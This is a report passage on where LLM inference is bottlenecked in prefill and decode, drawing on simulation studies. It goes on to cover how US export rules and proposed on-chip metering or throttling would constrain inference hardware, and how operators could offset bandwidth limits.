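| Memory bus width, one-eighth | 34% | 51% |
| Memory clock, one-eighth | 60% | 68% |
| Memory latency, eight times | 12% | 36% |
| L2 latency, eight times | 3% | 80% |
| L2 capacity, one-eighth | 80% | 3% |
| L2 response rate, one-eighth | 66% | 19% |
| L2 clock, one-eighth | 70% | 30% |
| Interconnect clock, one-eighth | 87% | 59% |
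| Shared-memory ports, one-eighth | 63% | 17% |

The capacity and latency of the L2 cache had almost opposite effects. In prefill, many cores use the same blocks of data, so the cache avoids many reads from main memory. When the simulated cache was cut from 16 "ways" (slots where a given piece of data can go) to two, it discarded blocks that the cores still needed, and the chip had to fetch them again. Decode uses each weight only once per step, so a smaller cache slows it little. Wang and colleagues saw a similar contrast on real GPUs, where attention kernels reused cached data much more in prefill than in decode.

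A longer delay hardly affects prefill because the cores have plenty of other arithmetic to do meanwhile, whereas in decode they soon run out of work. Prefill moves far more data between the L2 cache, the cores' own memory and the tensor cores, so it slows down more when the L2 cache responds less often or when a core can access fewer banks of its shared memory at once (the "ports" in the table).

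Six of the nine changes cut prefill speed by at least 60%, although none of them slowed the tensor cores. Prefill is compute-bound on a normal chip, but a chip that can't supply its tensor cores with data fast enough will still read prompts slowly.

Ma and Forzani also varied the number of rows while keeping the weight matrix the same. The multiplication changed from decode-like to prefill-like behavior between 512 and 1,024 rows. Some servers process a piece of one user's prompt together with other users' decode steps, so the number of rows in a step can fall on either side of this range.

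### Was the decode kernel short of bandwidth?

Ma and Forzani describe small-batch decode as bound by memory bandwidth. But the kernel tested lost 51% of its speed at one-eighth of the bus width, while a purely bandwidth-bound kernel would have lost 87.5%.

The size of the loss gives a rough idea of how much bandwidth the kernel used before the cut. Afterward, the kernel took 2.04 times as long, including the time to move data at one-eighth of the normal rate. At the normal rate, moving the data would therefore have taken at most 2.04 ÷ 8, or 26%, of the original time. The share would be 15% if the transfers didn't overlap with anything else. These estimates are inferred from the published percentages and assume that the narrower bus reduced bandwidth to an eighth. Even the 68% loss from the slower memory clock, which can also lengthen delays, would put the share at no more than 39%.

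The same reasoning suggests that waiting for the L2 cache took about 57–63% of the original time. The simulated kernel was apparently latency-bound, meaning it had too few bytes in flight to use the available bandwidth.

Other results from the study fit this explanation. When Ma and Forzani cut the memory clock and the bus width together, decode slowed by more than the product of the two separate slowdowns. A kernel with spare bandwidth would behave this way, because the spare bandwidth absorbs part of the first cut but is gone by the second. The change to prefill-like behavior also came later than the roofline model predicts. With 2-byte numbers, a multiplication of this shape should reach the A100's ridge point at about 160 rows.

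The time spent on attention supports the same conclusion. In a Llama-3-70B decode step with 128 sequences averaging 2,048 tokens, each layer reads about 1.07 GB of KV cache and 1.75 GB of weights. Attention therefore accounts for about 38% of the bytes read, but Ma and Forzani report that it took only a small fraction of the run time. They also found that memory bandwidth strongly limited decode attention, so the weight multiplications must have used the bandwidth much less efficiently.

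Real kernels also fall short of the ideal, though perhaps not by as much. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023), which introduced the LLMCompass simulator, reports that a real A100 reached 50% of its roofline speed on a 64-row multiplication. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the roofline model's predictions for whole decode steps on an H100 were off by 35–47%. Part of that error comes from the host computer's work at each step, which can't explain a shortfall inside one simulated kernel.

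A bandwidth cut would therefore probably slow well-tuned decode more than the table shows, and the effect of L2 latency may be smaller than shown. Decode attention was far less sensitive to L2 latency than the weight multiplications were. A longer context makes attention a larger part of each step, so the same delay would probably slow generation by less than 80%.

### Can a chip hide a longer delay?

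Basetti, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUFreeLinScaleLLM*, simulated decode on ordinary multicore processors and found that L2 cache latency was the first limit on the speedup from extra cores. To hide this delay, they made the processor fetch data 12 cache lines (64-byte blocks of memory) ahead. With up to 16 cores, only about 3% of requests to the L2 cache then failed to find their data there. Memory bandwidth became the main limit, and extra cores helped much less unless the chip also got more memory controllers.

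These processors are very different from GPUs, but newer GPUs also have better ways to fetch data ahead of time. Ding, Zhou and colleagues explain in *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) that the A100 can copy data into a core's memory while the core does other work. The H100 added a dedicated unit for copying large blocks this way. An H100 might therefore keep more bytes in flight and lose less speed than the simulated A100 when L2 latency rises. Its tensor cores can also read directly from shared memory, so the shared-memory ports could matter more or less than on an A100.

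Ma and Forzani expect the same general pattern on newer chips, though they say the order of the most effective cuts may change. Testing this in Accel-Sim would be difficult. Ding and colleagues say that simulators that follow individual instructions need a lot of new engineering for each GPU generation, and that without major extensions, Accel-Sim can only approximate the H100's generation and later ones.

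Requesting data earlier can compensate for only a limited delay, because a chip has a fixed amount of space for data in flight. A long enough delay will reduce its effective bandwidth even with perfect software.

### How much cache does prefill need?

The 80% loss from a smaller L2 cache is also uncertain. In LLMCompass, increasing a simulated A100's L2 capacity from 10 to 40 MB made prefill only 11.8% faster, so cutting the capacity to a quarter would reduce the speed by little more than a tenth. Ma and Forzani cut it to an eighth, which would leave 5 MB of a real A100's 40 MB. They found that speed fell sharply past a threshold, so the deeper cut may explain much of the difference between the two results.

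Software may explain some of it too. A GPU divides a large multiplication into blocks called tiles, and the best arrangement depends on cache size. LLMCompass searches for a good arrangement for each chip design. Ma and Forzani used kernels from Nvidia's CUTLASS library and argue that these already adapt well enough that little improvement is possible. The LLMCompass result is a reason to doubt this, and rewriting the kernels for a smaller cache might recover part of the lost speed.

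*HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that four Qwen3 models running on a real A100 left about 97% of the memory bandwidth idle during prefill with 4,096 tokens. On average, one-eighth of the bandwidth would have been more than enough. The simulated prefill kernel lost 34% of its speed with an eighth of the bus width, so it probably depended more on memory than typical prefill does.

Some steps in prompt reading (prefill) depend more on memory bandwidth than the average step does. In *SPAD*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025) used LLMCompass to simulate H100s running BLOOM-176B, a dense model. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40% made prefill take 17% longer. Most of the extra time came from operations such as normalization and softmax (which turns attention scores into proportions), because they do little arithmetic per byte.

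### Fewer cores or weaker cores?

Cutting arithmetic throughput slows prefill much more than token generation. In LLMCompass, an A100 with a quarter of its arithmetic throughput took 3.25 times as long to process a prompt but generated tokens only 0.1% more slowly at batch size 8.

Zhang, Ning and colleagues found that, at batch size 64, decode took 2% longer with about a fifth of the H100's cores removed and 22% longer with half removed.

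They also designed a chip for decode that has slightly more cores than the H100 but only about half its tensor throughput. With the same memory bandwidth as the H100, it averaged 97% of the H100's simulated decode speed, despite having smaller caches. Removing half the cores appears to slow decode more than weakening each core's tensor units, probably because cores also hold data and request more of it. The comparison is rough because the 97% is an average over several batch sizes and text lengths, and the decode chip could be noticeably slower than an H100 at batch sizes of 256 or more.

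When Ma and Forzani disabled cores in Accel-Sim, nearly every workload they tried slowed down, including graphics and scientific programs. Cuts to the L2 cache slowed those programs much less than they slowed the language-model kernels. Cutting shared memory also had less effect on them, except for one scientific program that relies heavily on that memory.

Chip designers can also exploit the difference between prompt reading (prefill) and token generation (decode). *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) searched for better designs within US export limits. The resulting designs improved decode by 27% but prefill by only 4% compared with an existing restricted chip.

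The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because David Wentzlaff of Princeton coauthored the A100 study, *SPAD*, the export-limit study and LLMCompass, and *SPAD* relies on LLMCompass for its results.

### A simulated clock cut

Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*, used a modified version of LLMCompass to simulate an accelerator with 2,048 GB per second of memory bandwidth. The simulated accelerator ran one layer of GPT-3 on eight sequences of 2,048 tokens, at clock speeds from 200 to 1,400 MHz. Prefill got faster as the clock speed rose across the whole range. Decode got faster only at the low end, and the team concluded that decode was compute-bound up to 400 MHz and memory-bound from 600 MHz.

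This change happens at a surprisingly high clock speed. The paper describes 108 cores with four arithmetic arrays each, which together could do about 221,000 operations per cycle. Decoding eight sequences together takes only about 8 FLOP per byte read from memory, so arithmetic shouldn't have limited decode until the clock fell to about 75 MHz.

The shared on-chip buffer, which serves as an L2 cache, may be the real cause. In LLMCompass's model of the A100, this buffer can move 5,120 bytes per cycle. At 400 MHz that is 2,048 GB per second, exactly the memory bandwidth in the simulation. If Atmer and colleagues kept this setting, the buffer could not have kept up with memory at clocks below 400 MHz, however fast the arithmetic units were.

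Limited arithmetic throughput could still explain the slowdown, because another passage in the paper gives a total of only 128 arrays. With so few, decode would become compute-bound at about 250 MHz, or about 500 MHz if the arrays padded the eight rows to 16. The simulation therefore shows that lowering the clock far enough slows decode, but it doesn't establish how much arithmetic throughput decode needs.

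## How did export rules come to count memory bandwidth?

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and each new rule has had to define which chips are too powerful. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, at first judged chips by their arithmetic throughput and the speed of the links between them. It didn't publish a limit on the memory bandwidth of finished AI chips until January 2026. The early rules were mainly meant to stop China from training advanced models, which probably explains much of the delay.

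### Arithmetic and links between chips

The October 2022 rule covered data-center chips that reached both of two thresholds. One was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. The other was a total transfer rate of 600 GB per second to and from other chips. The transfer rate excluded traffic with volatile memory, which includes DRAM, so the rule did not count memory bandwidth.

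Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 GB per second. But a chip below either threshold was exempt, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, which have the same peak AI arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but links cut to 400 GB per second.

### TPP and performance density

A year later, the bureau had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it dropped the test of chip-to-chip links and introduced two new measures:

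total processing performance (TPP) = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

TPP puts different number formats on one scale. The H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and half as many with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832 either way. The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368.

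The limit on performance density stops buyers from getting around the rule with many small chips. An eighth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,979, but its performance density would be about 19, the same as the whole chip's. If the H20 has the same area as the H100, 814 square millimeters, its performance density is about 2.9.

| Threshold in the 2023 rule | Tier | Does the H20 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
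| TPP of at least 4,800 | Upper | No |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Upper | No, the density is too low |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Lower | No, the TPP is 32 too low |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Lower | No, the density is too low |

The H100 was in the upper tier. Exporting data-center chips in that tier to China required a license, which the bureau would normally refuse. A company could export a lower-tier chip if it notified the bureau and the government raised no objection within 25 days. The H20 was in neither tier, but a TPP 1.4% higher would have put it in the lower one.

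None of these thresholds restricted memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more bandwidth than the H100. It could also restore the fast links it had removed from the H800. The H20's links run at 900 GB per second, more than twice the H800's rate.

The 2023 rule mentioned HBM only as a warning sign for chip factories. A factory had to look more closely at an order from a Chinese company if the finished product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors.

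The bureau also asked for ideas on hardware that would prevent large training runs, so that chips with it could be exempted from the controls. Its example was a group of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely with each other but at no more than 1 GB per second with anything outside the group. This could block the largest training runs, but it would do little to slow inference, because eight H20s can run a very large model, as the LMSYS test showed, and the text going in and out takes up very little bandwidth.

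### Controls on separate memory

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. According to the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), advanced AI models and supercomputers need the capacity and bandwidth that HBM provides. Without imported HBM, Chinese companies would find it harder to build their own AI chips.

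The new control set a threshold of 2 GB per second per square millimeter for memory bandwidth density, the bandwidth of a memory stack divided by its area. A stack covering 100 square millimeters would therefore need a license if its bandwidth exceeded 200 GB per second, a tenth of what a stack of HBM4 delivers.

An exception allowed US and allied companies to send less advanced HBM, with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB per second per square millimeter, to factories that package it with processors. In some cases the factory had to send the finished chips back to the exporter, which then counted the stacks inside. If the count was off by more than 1%, the exporter had to resolve the discrepancy before shipping more. If it couldn't, it had to report the discrepancy to the bureau within 60 days.

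But the HBM control didn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. When HBM is part of a larger product, the classification of that product decides whether it needs a license. A Chinese company that couldn't import the memory stacks could still buy H20s, each with 4 TB per second of HBM bandwidth.

### The H20's license requirement

The government closed this gap for the H20 in April 2025, without publishing a new general rule. On April 9 it told Nvidia that the company needed a license to export H20s to China, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the business news site Verdict. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308. Nvidia expected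 the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion.

This was apparently the first time that memory bandwidth had determined whether a US company needed a license to export a finished AI chip. But that doesn't prove officials were mainly worried about inference. They told Nvidia it needed a license because H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and US export rules define a supercomputer by its arithmetic throughput and physical size.

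In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licenses for the H20. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. The license requirement remained in place. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

### A limit on total DRAM bandwidth

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new H200 policy into effect in January 2026. Until then, the bureau had by default refused licenses to export such chips to China. Now it would consider each application individually if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second.

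Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined bandwidth between a chip and all its DRAM. It includes HBM in the same package and separate memory, such as the GDDR on graphics cards. If the chip reaches some DRAM through its links to other devices, the company can count that bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth instead, but must include it in one of the two figures. Memory built into the processor isn't DRAM, so it doesn't count.

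The table compares several chips with the limits. The last column gives ideal decode speeds for the earlier example of Llama-3.1-8B serving one user on one chip with 2,048 tokens of context.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth | Below both limits? | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes | 245 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s | Yes | 205 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes | 294 |
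| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes | 367 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 GB/s | No | 490 |
| Chip exactly at the limits | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s | No | 398 |

The rule names the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips below the limits. The MI325X's TPP is less than 1% under the maximum of 21,000, so the bureau may have chosen that figure to keep the chip within the limit. The H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, but its ideal decode speed is only 20% higher.

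The first published bandwidth limit for finished AI chips thus came as the bureau loosened the controls. In April 2025, a chip needed a license if it matched the H20's 4,000 GB per second. Nine months later, the bureau would consider licenses for chips with over 60% more bandwidth than the H20 and almost nine times its TPP.

The 2026 bandwidth limit changes how the bureau reviews applications for chips that already need a license, but not the 2023 thresholds that decide which chips need one. A chip with the H20's TPP and area but 8,000 GB per second of memory bandwidth would exceed the limit, yet neither the 2023 thresholds nor the 2026 rule would make its maker apply for a license. To require one, the government would have to impose a separate requirement, as it did for Nvidia in 2025.

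### What companies must declare

Companies that want an individual review must declare five specifications of the chip:

- TPP
- total DRAM bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth
- the capacity of the DRAM packaged with the processor
- peak power consumption at maximum TPP

They must also explain any changes to the specifications since they launched the chip. Interconnect bandwidth, which was one of the two tests in 2022, now has to be declared but has no limit.

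Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent US laboratory with no financial stake in the buyer or seller must test the chips, or a sample from each batch. The lab has to confirm that the first four specifications are no higher than declared, but the rule doesn't list power consumption among the figures to confirm.

The rule also doesn't set a procedure for measuring memory bandwidth or specify whether the limit applies to rated or achieved speed. Liu's H20 cluster reached 81% of its rated bandwidth. At that ratio, a lab testing a chip rated at 7,000 GB per second would measure only about 5,700, which could put the chip below the limit.

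Other conditions concern supply and security. A company's exports of a chip to China can't exceed half the amount it has shipped to US customers, and they can't delay US orders. The buyer must screen its customers to keep prohibited users, such as military ones, from using the chips remotely. Individual review is available only for shipments from the United States, so a company can't use it to send chips directly from a factory in another country.

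### Remote access

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to this kind of access. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the aim is to bring the rules on remote use closer to those on physical exports.

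The new rule went back to measuring arithmetic throughput. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Linked data centers count toward the same total. The rule covers the chips and all the memory inside them, but not HBM sold separately.

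Because the threshold ignores memory, the total bandwidth it allows depends on the chip:

| Chip | Most chips without exceeding 12 million TPP | Their total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 2,540 TB/s |
| H200 | 757 | 3,630 TB/s |
| MI325X | 573 | 3,440 TB/s |
| B200 | 333 | about 2,660 TB/s |

A data center could switch from H100s to H200s and gain 43% more memory bandwidth without using any more of its allowance. For memory-bound decode, this could mean up to 43% more tokens per second. Within the same allowance, B200s would provide over a quarter less bandwidth than H200s, so an operator that mainly wanted to generate text would have a reason to choose the older H200.

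### Should the United States restrict inference chips?

The case for restricting them starts with how people use a finished model. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in 2024 that AI models could digest large amounts of battlefield information and help governments track minorities and dissidents through face and voice recognition. All of these uses require inference. Limiting training might keep China from developing the best models, but it wouldn't stop anyone there from running existing models.

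It is also hard to restrict training without restricting inference, because reinforcement learning requires generating large amounts of text, and Alibaba has used H20s for this. Policymakers who want to slow Chinese AI development therefore have some reason to care about decode speed, even if they don't mind how people in China use chatbots. IFP and Somala both argued in 2025 for restricting the H20, partly because of its fast inference.

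Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls will push China to develop its own chips and shut American companies out of the market. Nvidia stands to gain from selling the chips, but others share the worry. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about controls that put only US companies at a disadvantage.

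How much a ban would help Chinese chipmakers depends on whether they lack customers or production capacity. Huawei's 910C could replace the H20 for much inference work, but in 2025 Huawei was already short of production capacity, and the controls on HBM made expanding harder. More customers wouldn't have helped much in the short run. Over several years, however, the extra revenue could pay for new factories, which would make Huang's argument stronger.

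Selling chips to China might not keep it dependent on American technology either. China's leaders have wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades, according to the bureau's 2024 rule. In 2025, Chinese regulators banned H20 imports even though the United States was willing to license them, which suggests the Chinese government would support domestic chipmakers with or without US controls. US restrictions on a chip also make little difference while China refuses to import it.

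## What would a limit on inference rate have to constrain?

Export controls restrict who can buy chips, while other proposals would limit how fast anyone may run AI, usually in FLOP/s. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments cap the rate of computation behind an AI system's outputs, starting at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Companies would also have to report any model that runs above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 1,000 H100s.

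The figure of 10²⁰ has appeared in US policy before. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a 2023 executive order made cloud companies report clusters that could do more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the capped rate as the computation used to produce an output divided by the time since the previous output. For a model that runs at a steady pace, the essay approximates this by the total speed of the cluster. The approximation works for prefill, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but greatly overstates the rate for decode. In the earlier example, an H100 running Llama-3.1-8B for one user does about 3.5 trillion FLOP/s, 1/280 of its peak. The cap would allow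 about 100,000 H100s if regulators counted peak speed, but about 28 million, each serving one user, if they counted the operations the chips actually perform.

Even a cap on total peak arithmetic speed would not directly limit memory bandwidth. If the cap equaled the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, an operator could instead use about 680,000 H20s, which would have eight times the total memory bandwidth.

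The cap wouldn't slow a single agent under either count. A model with a trillion active weights needs about 2 trillion FLOP per token, so it would reach the cap only at 50 million tokens per second. But Aguirre mainly wants to prevent runaway superintelligence. The chapter expects that to need enormous amounts of computation, so a cap on very large systems makes sense for that purpose. The chapter lists a separate "speed limit" on how fast a model may run, which could work by restricting which chips can connect to each other, or "by more sophisticated means".

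### What a chip could meter or throttle

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how a chip could enforce a limit itself. A regulator issues a license, a digital key that unlocks the chip for a set amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner gets a new license. The slowdown could affect everything the chip does or only one capability, such as memory transfers.

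They leave open which quantity to meter. Their candidates include arithmetic operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. The choice matters a great deal for inference. The table gives ideal figures for how much of an allowance one token would use when an H100 runs Llama-3.1-8B with 2,048 tokens of context.

| Work | Operations per token | Bytes moved per token | Chip time per token |
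|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt | 17 billion | 8 million | 0.017 ms |
| Generating for 64 users | 17 billion | 520 million | 0.16 ms |
| Generating for one user | 17 billion | 16 billion | 4.9 ms |

A meter that counts operations would count about the same number for each token, whether the token is in the prompt or generated. A meter that counts bytes read from memory would count about 2,000 times as many for a token generated for a single user as for a prompt token. An operator with a fixed allowance of bytes would therefore want large batches, which produce more tokens per byte but slow generation for each user.

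O'Gara and colleagues report that the researcher James Petrie favors metering clock cycles, because they are relatively hard to tamper with and are a good proxy for the number of operations in training. They are a poor proxy in decode, when the chip spends most cycles waiting for memory. A clock-cycle meter would in effect measure time, so it would count about 290 times as many cycles for the single user's token as for a token of the prompt.

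An allowance of operations also doesn't limit speed. If a regulator licensed an H100 for 1% of the operations it could do in a day, the owner could use the whole allowance in about 14 minutes by processing prompts at full speed. The owner could instead use the chip to generate text for one user at full speed all day, which would take only about a third of the allowance.

Ansari describes a plan from RAND, a US research organization, that would cut a GPU to 1% of its computational performance when its license expires. If the cut affected only arithmetic, the GPU could still generate text for one user at full speed. If the cut slowed the clock, the GPU would also request data from memory more slowly, which would slow generation.

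None of this hardware can yet withstand a determined owner. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, but its designers made them for debugging, and Ansari judges that secure on-chip metering still needs research. A simple licensing scheme could come sooner. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could add such a scheme within a year to existing chips that have certain common security features.

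### The example under different limits

The next table applies several limits to the same model and chip. As before, the figures are ideal bounds, and each sequence has 2,048 tokens of context.

| Limit on the H100 | Time to read a 2,048-token prompt | Tokens per second, one user | Tokens per second, 64 users together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 ms | 205 | 6,450 |
| Arithmetic at 15% | 230 ms | 205 | 6,450 |
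| Arithmetic at 1% | 3.4 s | 205 | 580 |
| Bandwidth at 15% | 34 ms | 31 | 970 |
| Arithmetic and bandwidth at 15% | 230 ms | 31 | 970 |

Cutting arithmetic throughput to 15%, about the level of the H20, makes processing the prompt take almost seven times as long and leaves generation speed unchanged. Cutting bandwidth by the same proportion mainly slows generation and has little effect on prompt processing. Limiting both slows each phase by about as much as the single limit that affects it more.

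With reduced bandwidth, prefill would take 34 ms only if the chip overlapped the arithmetic almost perfectly with reading the weights, which would take 32 ms. Without any overlap, prefill would take about 66 ms. Prompts much shorter than 2,000 tokens would become memory-bound.

Software can increase the slowdown from an arithmetic limit or reduce the slowdown from a bandwidth limit. The arithmetic rows assume that the chip wastes no operations on padding. If the software pads a single sequence to 8 rows, an H100 with 1% of its arithmetic throughput generates about 77 tokens per second for one user instead of 205. Plain PyTorch took about 16 ms per token in Chen's test of this model, or about 62 tokens per second. Its speed could therefore fall by only half before reaching the 31 tokens per second that the bandwidth limit allows.

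### The speed of an agent and the number of agents

Limited to 1% of its arithmetic throughput, the H100 can generate at most about 580 tokens per second in total. An operator could run two agents at about 200 tokens per second each, or 64 agents at 9 each. Without the limit, the 64 agents would each get about 101. An arithmetic limit therefore reduces how many fast agents a chip can run, but it doesn't prevent an operator from running one.

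With bandwidth cut to 15% of its normal level, no agent on the chip gets more than 31 tokens per second, even if it has the chip to itself. Total throughput falls by 85%, so the limit also restricts the number of agents. Bandwidth is the more direct target if the worry is that a single AI might act too fast for people to respond, as in Ma and Forzani's argument for throttling. Limiting either bandwidth or arithmetic throughput helps against a very large number of copies working in parallel.

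However, an arithmetic limit can also slow agents when they read. The table compares the average coding-agent call from the earlier example, with its 520 output tokens, with a call in which the agent reads the same amount but writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. It assumes that decode remains memory-bound and that a bandwidth limit doesn't slow prefill.

| Limit | Average coding call | Call with long reasoning |
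|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 s | 201 s |
| Arithmetic at 15% | 9.6 s | 204 s |
| Arithmetic at 1% | 71 s | 266 s |
| Bandwidth at 15% | 35 s | 1,334 s |

A severe arithmetic limit makes the coding call 12 times as long, even though the agent still writes at full speed. For an agent that mostly thinks, the same limit makes a call only about a third longer. An operator can reduce the delay by caching more of the prompt, but prompt caching doesn't speed up the writing.

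### How an operator could offset a bandwidth limit

Users care about tokens per second, but a bandwidth limit restricts bytes per second. An operator can get around part of the limit by moving fewer bytes per token or by reading from more memory at once. The table shows how a few changes would affect inference on H100s whose bandwidth has been cut to 15% of normal.

| Change | Tokens per second, one user | Tokens per second, 64 users together |
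|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 970 |
| 4-bit weights | 117 | 1,520 |
| KV cache a fifth as large | 31 | 1,650 |
| Model split over eight chips | about 210 | about 7,200 |

**Fewer bits per weight.** Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the weights from 16 to 4 GB, so the chip has a quarter as much to read. In Chen's test on the L4, which has an eleventh of the H100's bandwidth, the best 4-bit program cut the time per token from 62 to 17 ms. The H100 took 12 ms with 16-bit weights and CUDA Graphs, so changing the number format closed most of the gap between the two chips.

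Compressing a model also takes little compute. According to Patel and Singh, the method GPTQ can reduce a model with 175 billion weights to three or four bits per weight in a few GPU-hours. But an operator can do this only once. An operator who already uses 4-bit weights when the limit takes effect has little left to gain, because going much lower tends to damage the model's answers.

**Smaller or sparser KV caches.** Query heads can share keys and values, latent attention can compress them, and sparse attention can read only some of them. Patel and Singh estimate that latent attention makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than in a model where every head has its own keys and values. Chen's measurements on the L40S, a GPU with about a quarter of the H100's bandwidth, suggest that a smaller cache reduces the slowdown from long contexts. When the context grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens,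 the time per token rose by about 31 ms for Llama-3.1-8B and 14 ms for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose cache is less than half as large. Both increases were far larger than the extra bytes can explain, so the software was handling long caches badly.

A smaller cache does little for a single user with a short context, since nearly all the bytes are weights. It mainly helps an operator serve many users or long texts. It is harder to adopt than 4-bit weights, because a developer usually has to train or convert the model for a new kind of attention.

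**Larger batches** let more users share each reading of the weights. With bandwidth at 15%, increasing the batch from 64 to 238 sequences would raise the H100's total from 970 to about 1,500 tokens per second, but each user's speed would fall from 15 to 6. Ant Group's H20s showed the same trade-off in practice. Batching therefore offsets a limit on the number of agents but slows each agent further.

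Speculative decoding works the other way, speeding up individual users by spending arithmetic that a bandwidth limit leaves idle.

### Spreading a model over more chips

The most complete way around a limit on each chip is to use more chips. Eight H100s, each limited to 15% of its normal bandwidth, together have 1.2 times the bandwidth of one unrestricted H100. If they split Llama-3.1-8B between them and exchange results twice per layer, at 10 microseconds per exchange, they take about 4.7 ms per token, which is as fast as one unrestricted H100. Patel and Singh list H100 prices of $25,000 to $30,000, so the operator would pay $200,000 to $240,000 for eight chips instead of buying one. A limit on each chip therefore makes fast generation more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

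The same approach works for larger models, although the gains shrink. According to the formula in Davies and colleagues' LIMINAL model, cutting bandwidth to 15% of its original level on all 128 chips in their Llama-3-405B example would reduce the speed from 776 to about 186 tokens per second, still more than twice the speed of eight unrestricted chips. The LMSYS test on eight H20s confirms that splitting a model across chips can deliver high speeds on real hardware.

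A regulator could respond by restricting the links between chips, because the chips must finish exchanging data in every layer before they can generate a token. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in large groups. If each took 10 microseconds instead, the 128 chips would generate about 220 tokens per second, even with their full memory bandwidth. For a single user, delay matters more than the links' bandwidth because the chips exchange only small results.

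A limit could also constrain the number of connected chips, which is one way to build Aguirre's speed limit. O'Gara and colleagues describe fixed groups of chips that can communicate quickly only with each other, and caps that a regulator could adjust. They also warn that an operator might route data through the host computer instead of the direct links, though more slowly. The groups would have to be small, because eight chips are enough to undo the bandwidth limit in the Llama example.

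Limits on arithmetic have the same weakness. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favors tamper-proof caps on the number of operations, acknowledges that a developer could divide a large training run into pieces that each stay below the cap.

### Weights in on-chip memory

The on-chip memory that Groq and Cerebras use for weights is SRAM, which a rule on DRAM bandwidth doesn't count.

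Patel and Singh give figures for both designs. A Groq chip holds about 230 MB and reads it at 80 TB per second, 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Because each chip holds so little, serving a Llama model with 70 billion weights takes about 576 chips in nine racks. Together they give each user about 300 tokens per second, roughly ten times as many as an H100. Cerebras makes a chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 21,000 TB per second. Its memory is more than enough to hold Llama-3.1-8B in 16-bit format.

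The January 2026 export rule limits memory bandwidth but counts only DRAM, so its bandwidth limit doesn't cover chips that use only on-chip memory. A Groq chip, for example, has a DRAM bandwidth of zero. It does 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000, well below the rule's limit of 21,000. It would therefore qualify for individual review on both measures, although it reads its weights more than 12 times as fast as the DRAM limit allows. The Cerebras wafer's TPP is many times the limit, so a rule that also limits arithmetic would cover it.

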